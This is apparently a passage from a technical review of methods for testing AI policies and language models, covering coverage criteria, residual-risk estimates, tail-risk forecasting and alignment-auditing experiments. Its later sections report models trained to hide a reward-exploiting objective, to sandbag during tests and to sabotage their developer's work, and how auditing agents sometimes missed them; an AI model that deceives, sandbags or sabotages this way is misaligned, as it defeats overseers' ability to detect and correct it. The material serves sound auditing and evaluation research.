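A test case in Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiment has 66 numbers. If each is limited to three values, there are 3⁶⁶, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible test cases, too many for any suite to cover. But there are only C(66, 2) × 3² = 2,145 × 9 = 19,305 ways to pair the values of two different numbers. Each test covers 2,145 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least nine tests.

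Random testing soon covers every pair. If all values are equally likely, a random test contains any given pair with probability 1/9. After 100 tests, the expected number of missing pairs is 19,305 × (8/9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15. The roughly 2,400 random tests that Kang and colleagues ran in 12 hours would also cover practically every combination of four values. Pair coverage therefore can't show that a long guided search was more thorough than random testing. It is more useful when only a few tests can be run, because a program can pick a small suite that contains every pair.

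Three values per parameter is also a coarse division. If a crash needs four parameters to fall in particular tenths of their ranges, it occurs in one random test in 10,000, so 2,400 tests have a 79% chance of missing it. A suite can therefore cover every four-way combination of the coarse values and still miss the crash.

Combination coverage also works for language-model agents. ToolHazard has 87 tasks and six attack formats, which make 522 task-format pairs. A tester who ran every task with only the basic format would cover all the tasks but only 17% of the pairs. From that figure, the tester would have known not to rely on GPT-5's near-perfect result against the basic format.

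### Cells of a behaviour archive

The fraction of cells filled in a quality-diversity search's archive can serve as a coverage criterion based on what the policy did. Mazouni and colleagues suggest measuring coverage, which is otherwise hard to assess for neural-network policies, by the diversity of behaviour. Computing the fraction requires neither access to the network nor a task reward, so it suits policies pretrained without a task.

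The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many cells the policy could fill. If a search fills 500 cells of a 50 × 50 grid, coverage is 20%. But if the policy can reach only 600 cells, the search has found 83% of them. Coverage can also fall when a policy improves. For example, a policy that always lands a spacecraft gently in the middle of the pad will fill very few cells, however many times it is tested.

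### Mutation scores

A mutation score measures whether the tests would notice a change in the policy. The tester makes many altered copies, called mutants, for example by adding noise to the network's weights or removing neurons, then runs the suite on each:

mutation score = mutants that the suite tells apart from the original / mutants that behave differently from the original.

Testers usually cannot determine which mutants behave exactly like the original, so they may have to divide by the total number of mutants instead.

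Unlike the other criteria, the mutation score also tests the oracle. If the oracle records only collisions, a mutant that drives along an empty pavement will pass every test, which lowers the score. Because results vary randomly between runs, the tester needs repeated runs to compare a mutant with the original. If the original fails 7 runs in 100 and a mutant fails 9, the difference could easily be chance. At 18 seconds per test, running 1,000 CARLA tests on each of 100 mutants would take about 21 days.

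The score also depends on how subtle the mutants are. Almost any test will detect a mutant that fails immediately, so a suite can detect hundreds of these and still miss behaviour tied to a rare trigger.

### Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage criteria are based on an assumption from ordinary software testing that tests which exercise more of a system find more of its faults. This is hard to check because larger suites both cover more and find more failures. Suppose each test visits one of 400 states at random and has a 1% chance of failing, whichever state it visits. A suite of 100 tests covers about 22% of the states and finds one failure on average, while a suite of 1,000 covers about 92% and finds ten. Coverage and failures rise together, even though choosing tests for their coverage would not make a suite of the same size find more failures.

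To separate the two effects, a researcher can compare suites of the same size:

1. Run a large pool of tests, say 10,000, and record what each one covers and any fault it reveals.
2. Draw several hundred random suites of equal size from the pool.
3. Calculate how strongly coverage correlates with the number of distinct faults across these suites.
4. Repeat with other sizes.

With policies, the suites should also have similar total numbers of steps. A run that ends in an early crash visits few states, so suites with many crashes would otherwise tend to have low coverage.

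Neuron coverage has done badly in empirical tests of whether it helps find defects. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing it led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, one of which found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural inputs. That study attributed the success of high-coverage tests mostly to their generators, which were already searching for adversarial examples.

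Surprise coverage has better results. Guo and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues (2024) built test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while criteria that use neuron outputs did not. But adversarial examples are unusual inputs by design, so the result mainly shows that surprise coverage responds to unusual inputs. It might do less well on a failure in a simple, ordinary-looking maze. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some criteria did correlate with errors, but the correlations changed with the size of the suite and the dataset. Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) found mutation scores more sensitive to errors than either neuron coverage or surprise measures.

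Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) studied two deep Q-networks, which choose actions by their estimated future reward, on the MountainCar task. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), the study showed that high neuron coverage can't be linked to high reward. This is a reason to doubt that neuron coverage indicates a good policy, but it is weak evidence about testing, because reward measures how well a policy performs, not how many faults a test suite finds, and both networks had the same simple task.

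Shi and colleagues found that reward tended to be lower when state coverage was higher, and they used this to select tests that might reveal errors. This result is more encouraging, but poor performance could be raising coverage rather than the other way round, since an agent that wanders lost visits many states and earns little reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* says that how to judge whether a policy has been tested enough is an open question. On this evidence, a target such as 90% neuron coverage would be hard to justify.

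### Weighting states by how much the decision matters

Most coverage criteria give every state equal weight, although in many states any action is safe. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, concentrate on states where a bad choice would do the most damage. Their method needs a complete model of the environment, with every state, every action and the probability of each result. From the model they calculate two estimates for each state s:

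- e_opt(s) is the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the best possible choice wherever it hasn't been tested.
- e_pes(s) is the same probability if it makes the worst possible choice there.

The importance of a state is the largest difference that one action can make to the optimistic estimate:

rank(s) = max over actions a and a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)].

For example, suppose an agent stands next to lava. If it steps forward, its best remaining chance of staying safe is 20%, and if it turns away, it is 100%. The rank is 0.8. On open floor every action leaves a 100% chance, so the rank is 0. It is also 0 in a state where the agent is certain to fall in, because no choice can help. The method then repeats four steps:

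1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the required level of safety, and as unsafe if even its optimistic estimate falls short.
3. Look up the policy's action in the highest-ranked states.
4. Remove the actions it didn't choose from the model.

The tester can prove a state safe before checking every decision that might follow, because the pessimistic estimate is calculated using the worst possible outcome for each unchecked decision.

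Pranger and colleagues first tried this in a gridworld of 7 by 7 squares and four headings, where slippery tiles surround the lava. After 33 policy decisions, the method had classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Ordinary state coverage would have been 17% at that point. When they picked states at random and made the same calculations, they had to check almost every state to classify them all.

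They also tested drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states and different amounts of wind. In one comparison, ranking the states cut the total time from about 30 minutes to four and a half. At the second-highest wind setting, the method found 15 states where the controller was unsafe but could have been safe, while random testing produced 613 failed test cases. At the highest setting, the method found 775 such states and random testing produced 1,120 failures. Most of the 613 failures probably came from states that no controller could have made safe, or from unlucky gusts, since only 15 unsafe states were avoidable at that setting.

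A shortcut tried on a skiing game with about 2.2 million states was to group similar important states, test a fifth of each group and mark the whole group as unsafe if any test failed. It needed up to five times fewer tests and cut the total time from 127 minutes to 86, but it loses the guarantee, because a group that passes can still contain an untested unsafe state.

The proofs apply only to the model, and they assume a policy whose action depends on nothing but the current state. A policy with memory would bring back the history problem. For a simulator like CARLA, where no complete model exists, a tester could estimate importance by forcing different actions and comparing the results, much as ARCS does to find critical states. Those estimates could then serve as weights:

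weighted coverage = total importance of tested states / total importance of all states.

If only 20 of the gridworld's 400 states matter and a suite visits the other 380, ordinary coverage is 95% and weighted coverage is zero. But the weights depend on a definition of harm, so they don't help find abilities nobody has thought to worry about.

### Test suites for more than one policy

Coverage figures for two policies are hard to compare if each policy had its own tests. To choose shared tests, the method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* runs a set of m policies on each candidate test x and gives it the score

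difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise.

The method sorts tests into the cells of an archive by how much the policies' observations differ and how confident the policies are in their actions, and keeps the hardest test in each cell. It requires one policy to pass each test, which ensures that the test is solvable.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four small video games and counted a test as failed if the game ended within ten steps. They applied the method to failures that MDPFuzz had found in one policy. They used 15 policies to select the tests and 20 others to measure how hard those tests were. The table shows approximately how often those 20 policies failed.

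| | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable failures of one policy | 42% | 24% | 50% | 88% |
| Tests selected by 15 policies | 47% | 41% | 61% | 94% |

Failures transferred much better in some games than in others. In Space Invaders, tests that defeated one policy defeated most of the rest, so there was little left for the selection to improve. In Breakout, a test that defeated one policy defeated only about a quarter of the others on average.

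The archive usually made the tests more varied. Compared with taking the 2,500 hardest tests, it raised the number of different observations per test by about half in Asterix and Seaquest, and from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders. In Breakout, the number fell from 14 to 12.

Using more policies makes the selected tests harder, but with diminishing returns. Going from five policies to 20 raises the highest possible difficulty from 0.8 to 0.95 but requires four times as many runs.

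A reusable suite can catch common weaknesses early in development, but it is poor at finding hidden behaviour specific to one policy. A test that only one of 15 policies fails has a difficulty of 0.07, so almost any other failure in the same cell will replace it. Tests that all 15 fail score zero, even if a better policy could pass them. A tester should therefore run the reusable suite first, then search for failures specific to the target.

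### Choosing and reporting a criterion

The choice of criterion depends on what the tester wants to find out:

| Purpose | Criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prove safety in a small, fully modelled environment | Importance-weighted states | The model may be wrong |
| Check that a suite varies the conditions of a known task | Combinations of parameters | Coarse values hide narrow failures |
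| Find abilities that nobody requested | Cells of a behaviour archive, with more than one descriptor | The number of reachable cells is unknown |
| Find behaviour that depends on history | Sequences, or states of the policy's memory | The list grows very quickly |
| Compare versions of a policy | A fixed, reusable suite | It favours weaknesses that policies share |
| Check whether the tests and oracle would notice a change | Mutation score | The mutants may be too easy to detect |

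The table omits neuron coverage because the evidence for it is poor. It may still help testers spot gaps in a suite. If a neuron was often active in training but stays inactive throughout testing, the suite may be missing something the policy learned.

A coverage report should give the percentage and describe the list of items to cover, including how the tester divided each variable and whether any items are impossible. Dividing a variable into ten ranges instead of three can reduce coverage from 100% to a much smaller figure with the same tests. The report should also give the number of tests and steps, and the coverage achieved by a random suite of the same size. Random tests can achieve high coverage too, and in the earlier example 1,000 of them covered 92% of 400 states.

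A search that keeps tests based on a coverage criterion will usually reach high coverage on that criterion, so the tester should also report coverage on measurements the search did not use.

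## Estimating what the search has not found

Coverage measures how much of a list the tests exercised, not how likely the policy is to do something new in the next run. A tester can estimate that likelihood from counts in the test records, but the right calculation depends on how the search chose its tests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy passes n independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

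(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%. The approximation is slightly cautious for small n. With 20 tests it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 13.9%.

A low upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures. A policy that passes 1,000 tests could fail 3,000 times in a million runs and remain within the bound.

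The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Suppose a driving policy passes 1,000 tests, only ten of which are on wet roads. The overall bound is 0.3%, but passing ten tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on wet roads. If 30% of real trips are on wet roads, the policy could fail on almost 8% of all real trips.

An unreliable oracle also weakens the bound. If the oracle detects a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(nd), so an oracle that misses half the failures doubles the bound. A guided search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because it didn't draw its tests from normal use.

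### Behaviours that appear exactly once

The 3/n bound needs a definition of failure and a record without any. The Good-Turing estimate needs neither, so it also suits policies pretrained without a task. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. It estimates the chance that the next run will show something new:

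chance of a new behaviour ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of runs.

Suppose a tester runs a humanoid policy 200 times with random skill codes and sorts the runs by what the robot did:

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Standing | 90 |
| Walking | 60 |
| Turning | 30 |
| Crouching | 12 |
| Kneeling | 3 |
| Crawling, hopping, spinning, rolling, cartwheel | 1 each |

Five behaviours appeared once, so the next run has about a 5/200 = 2.5% chance of showing a new one. To see why this works, let behaviour i occur in a fraction pᵢ of runs. It appears exactly once in n runs with probability n·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding these up over all behaviours and dividing by n gives

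Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1),

which is exactly the chance that a run shows a behaviour that n − 1 earlier runs all missed.

The estimate does not show how many behaviours remain or whether any of them is dangerous. A 2.5% chance of a new behaviour could come from five behaviours that each occur once in 200 runs, or from 250 that each occur once in 10,000.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the runs. Under Kang and colleagues' strict rule for telling crashes apart, nearly every crash is the only one of its type, so the estimate stays near 100% however long the search continues. When they grouped crashes by similarity, some searches had only two large groups, which would make the estimate zero. A tester should choose the grouping before looking at the counts, and check whether a slightly finer grouping changes the estimate.

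### Residual risk in software testing

*STADS* (2018), by the software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme, applied this idea to fuzzing ordinary programs. Residual risk is the chance that the next test reveals a fault not yet found. Nobody can measure it directly, but if every such fault would also count as new behaviour, it can't exceed the chance that the next test reveals new behaviour. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is therefore an approximate upper limit on residual risk.

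The formula has to change when one run can exercise many items, as a run through a gridworld visits many squares. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a short branch, which most inputs take, and a rare one about a thousand steps long. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is 4/99, or about 4%. The next run enters the long branch, so 1,021 pieces of code have now run exactly once and the estimate rises to 1,021/100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability.

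Lee and Böhme correct for this by counting runs instead of items. They divide the number of runs that reached at least one item no other run reached by the total number of runs. In the example, three runs qualify, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the ordinary formula's.

In four programs with known bugs, even the better estimate overstated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most new code contains no bug. It would probably be too high for policies as well, since most new movements are harmless. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence of danger, though a low one is still reassuring.

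### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every run comes from the same distribution. A fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it adds a test case to its pool, because it then starts producing variations of it. Suppose it keeps a test case in which a robot crawls. The next hundred variations may include 30 more crawls, so crawling no longer counts as a behaviour seen once, although the fuzzer has barely explored similar test cases. This lowers the estimated chance of finding something new, even though the actual chance may have risen.

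Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. They proposed two kinds of correction:

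- The Reset estimator counts only what has happened since a recent addition to the pool, because the distribution has stayed the same since the latest addition.
- The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each test case in the pool, using only that test case's mutants. It then averages these estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks the test case.

The following pool shows how much the local estimates can matter:

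| Test case | Chance of being picked | Mutants run | Behaviours seen once among them | Local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| B | 30% | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| C | 20% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The weighted average is 0.25% + 0.9% + 8%, or about 9%. Pooling all 510 runs would give at most 9/510 = 1.8%, because the many uneventful mutants of A would hide how little the fuzzer has explored around C.

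Neither correction is accurate enough to set a precise stopping point. Lee and Böhme compared estimates from both with what fuzzers later found in eight programs. The Reset estimates were too low by an average factor of about 2,600, which could lead a tester to stop much too early. The Mean Local estimates were too high by a factor of about 70, or about 33 when they counted runs instead of items. An overestimate is the safer error, but it can keep a tester searching long after the search has stopped being useful.

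These experiments used ordinary programs, which a fuzzer can run thousands of times per second. For a policy, a simpler check is to stop the search and run a fresh random sample. If k of n fresh runs show a behaviour that isn't on the search's list, k/n is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a run in ordinary use will show something the search missed. If k is zero, the 3/n bound applies. Lee and Böhme scored their estimators with a similar check, continuing each campaign and counting the runs that reached new code.

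### Capture-recapture from two search methods

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. A tester can do the same with two search methods. If they find n₁ and n₂ behaviours, of which m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one method finds 40 behaviours, another finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. The second method found 6 of the first method's 40, or 15%. If it finds 15% of all behaviours, then its 30 findings are 15% of the total, which is 30/0.15 = 200. The two lists together contain 64 different behaviours, so about 136 remain unfound. If the lists had shared only 2 behaviours, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 2 = 600.

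Such a small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. If there are 200 behaviours and the methods work independently, they will usually have between two and ten behaviours in common, so the estimate could be anything from 120 to 600 by chance alone.

Dependence between the two methods can cause an even larger error, and more searching with the same methods won't remove it. Most searches find the same easy behaviours. Suppose 20 of the 200 behaviours are so easy that each method finds 18 of them, and the methods find 22 and 12 of the other 180. The two lists would then share about 18 behaviours on average, and the estimated total would be about 68 instead of 200. The tester would have found about 52 behaviours and would conclude that the work was three-quarters done.

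If the methods search different places, the estimate will be too high rather than too low. For example, a method that varies only the terrain and one that only pushes the robot may find almost no behaviours in common. A narrow definition of "the same behaviour" also raises the estimate. Kang and colleagues' fuzzers had hardly any failing starting states in common, so counting each state as a separate behaviour would give an enormous total, even if the fuzzers all kept finding the same few faults.

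Shared blind spots are probably the more common problem, since many search methods use the same test space, oracle and reward. When the methods search the same test space and the tester matches behaviours sensibly, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum, because it can't include behaviours that neither method can find.

### Why the worst results look worse than they are

Testers often report how a policy does on its worst test cases. If they use the same runs to select those cases and to score them, the score will be too low, because the policy did badly on some of them only by chance.

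Gilewicz and colleagues, who compared ways of choosing training terrain for four-legged robots, demonstrated this with a simulation. They gave 2,000 levels a true success rate of 0.5 and simulated four episodes on each. All the levels were equally hard, but the worst-scoring quarter averaged 0.19. By chance, about 6.25% of levels have no successes in four episodes and about 25% have one. The worst quarter therefore consists of all the levels with none and some of those with one, so its average is (6.25% × 0 + 18.75% × 0.25) / 25% ≈ 0.19.

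They corrected this with cross-fitting. They ran every level in two separate passes of four episodes, ranked the levels on one pass, and scored the worst quarter on the other. They then swapped the passes and averaged the two scores. In the simulation this gave 0.49.

The correction also matters for real results. On the robot W01-TEK, the best training method succeeded in 91.2% of episodes on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. Its cross-fitted score on the worst quarter of levels was also 91.2%, so the levels that looked hard in one pass were no harder in the other. Even if every level had that success rate, selecting the worst quarter and scoring it on the same four episodes would have given about 71%, wrongly suggesting that the robot was weak on certain terrain.

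Cross-fitting has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Four episodes are too few to identify the worst levels reliably, so some ordinary ones are included in the selected quarter. If a quarter of the levels were impossible for the policy and the rest had a success rate of 0.5, the cross-fitted score would be about 0.08 instead of zero. Running more episodes on each level reduces both biases.

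### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

The 3/n bound treats every passed test alike, although some passes are much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast what a language model will do at a scale that nobody has tested. For each query, it measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response shows a chosen behaviour. This is the counterpart of f(x), the chance of failure on one test case. A model will usually pass a single test on a query that elicits harmful instructions once in 10,000 attempts, but that query indicates a greater risk than one that elicits them once in a million.

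The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the worst query among n.

With this score, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, so the forecast continues at that rate:

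| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

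The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The line-fitting method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the bell-curve method did so in 72%.

In another experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions that offered a misaligned option, such as avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the assistant's highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the sample had made the option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

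Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific text, which can be computed directly from a language model's output probabilities without sampling. A robot policy doesn't allow this, so measuring an f(x) of one in a million would take millions of runs from the same start. For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model to reduce the number of whole responses that must be sampled. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples at that rate would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

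### Where the forecasts fail

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that extending the fitted line assumes that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the sample includes the kinds of task that will score highest there. Suppose one kind of task makes up one query in 5,000 and is very likely to cause harm. A sample of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such tasks, but a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about 20. If the sample misses them, the forecast describes only the other tasks and could be much too low. In one case in the paper that used natural prompts, the highest scores in deployment lay above the fitted line.

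Jones and colleagues' tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the sample always came from the same distribution as the queries they forecast. In practice, users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. A small trial with real users can make the sample more realistic, but it can't account for later changes.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 alone that adapt rare-event methods to language models. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to checking, among other things, whether the fitted curve matches the data and whether the result changes with the cut-off for the tail. A tester who uses the line-fitting method could at least refit the line to the five or 20 highest scores instead of the top ten, and distrust a forecast that changes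 a lot.

A forecast can complement a search by estimating how often a kind of behaviour will occur once the policy is in use, but the tester has to specify the behaviour first.

All of these methods can miss a behaviour that depends on an exact trigger. If a policy behaves normally until it receives one particular long password, a random sample will contain no failures, the triggered behaviour will not appear even once, and the elicitation probabilities of other queries will not indicate that it exists. Theoretical results show that some trigger-dependent behaviours cannot be found with any feasible number of queries, however cleverly the tester chooses them.

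## What automated tests add to human oversight

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary policy can do, so a tester can't check how much a search has missed. Researchers get round this by training a known behaviour into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and recording who finds it. If some auditors have automated help and others don't, the same experiment shows what automation adds. Few studies make that comparison, and nearly all of them use language models.

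### People and agents on the same models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

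Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that later tried the same task. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn the network's internal activity into readable clues. It found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

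Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Pooling many agents therefore did no better than running four and recognising the right answer, so pooling probably lost some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on this same game, which may have inflated its single-run and pooled success rates. The human result is uncertain too, because three successes from four teams are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

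Two other games included models with nothing planted, so they could also reveal false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three benign models and two that sandbagged, meaning they hid abilities during tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign versions of a Claude model and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work.

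| Game | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (1 model) | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| | One agent | Found it in 13% of runs |
| | Many agents, findings pooled | Found it 42% of the time |
| Sandbagging (2 of 5 models) | Human team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| | Same team, 80 more hours, allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
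| Sabotage (3 of 5 models) | Agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| | One person using the agent's results, 2 hours | All 5 classified correctly |

The sandbagging game shows that skilled people are not a reliable standard either. In the first phase, the team flagged all three benign models, some of which had harmless oddities meant to mislead it. In the second phase, the team got two out of five right, the same score as calling every model a sandbagger. It could now train the models, and a single correct example was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, but such training sometimes raised the benign models' scores as well.

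The sabotage game is the clearest comparison between an agent working alone and an agent working with a person. Anthropic's version of Petri, the auditor that improvises whole scenarios, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the three saboteurs the evidence did not appear in the overall report or the average scores. A few high scores barely change the average of so many transcripts. If 2,090 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour and ten score 10, the average is 2.04. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and a score for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful.

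Nobody in this game worked without Petri, so the game doesn't measure what the person would have found alone. Some of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks, so a person would need to read at least 300 ordinary transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing any, which would be hard to do in two hours. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and that the agent alone would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with a released model.

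### AuditBench: one agent, many tools

A single game gives little evidence about which tools help. AuditBench has 56 target models, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two methods of planting them and two methods of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questions a target, writes up to 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

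| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A version of the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many prompts that begin the target's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs the target on them and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often neglected them, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

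Some tools misled the investigator. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Petri's transcripts helped the investigator find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they lowered the count from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them.

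The scoring doesn't count false alarms. Even with the best tool, if each successful run contains one correct guess, only about 6% of all guesses are right, though some of the others may describe real quirks of the underlying model. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. They also don't measure how well human auditors would do, because the agent takes their place.

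Later work trains models to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants known behaviours in many copies of a base model, then trains one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new model built from the same base. With it, the investigator's success rate on AuditBench was 59%. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench lists one at 58%, so the lead may be only one percentage point. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) creates extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models. This raised the rate at which AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

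The add-on also produces false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the two models from the sandbagging game, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19% of such answers would come from sandbaggers, so an auditor would have to compare rates over many answers rather than trust any single one. On a replica of the model with the hidden objective, the model reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but never stated the objective that connected them.

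### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behaviour that emerges by itself may be spread more widely. How easily a planted behaviour is found also depends on how researchers plant it. The raw-text tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the overall figures imply a rate of about 31% for models trained on examples of it. Nobody knows which training method, if either, produces behaviours that resemble natural ones.

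A planted behaviour can also be harder to find than a natural one. The sandbagging models came from a team that was trying to defeat the auditors, whereas a fault that arises by accident may leave obvious signs. Some of the difficulty could also arise because training instilled the behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently the versions built on the smaller Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Seven passed, so an auditor who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find.

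One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the problem of pretrained policies. Usually, their add-on learns from a clean base model and is then used to find behaviour added by later training. In this experiment, they planted the behaviour in the base model before training the add-on. The rate of correct self-descriptions dropped from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for the other. The evidence is limited because it covers only two behaviours, both planted, but it suggests that success on newly added behaviour may overstate success on behaviour from pretraining.

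A failed audit in these experiments is therefore more informative than a successful one. An audit has a serious gap if it misses a saboteur that makes no attempt to hide. Even if it catches the saboteur, it may still miss a natural behaviour that appears less often or looks less strange.

### A machine's discovery in human hands

The cyclic attack on KataGo exposed a weakness that nobody had planted, and people learned to use it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the trained attacker's game records and then played the attack without computer help. On the public server KGS, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000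 visits per move.

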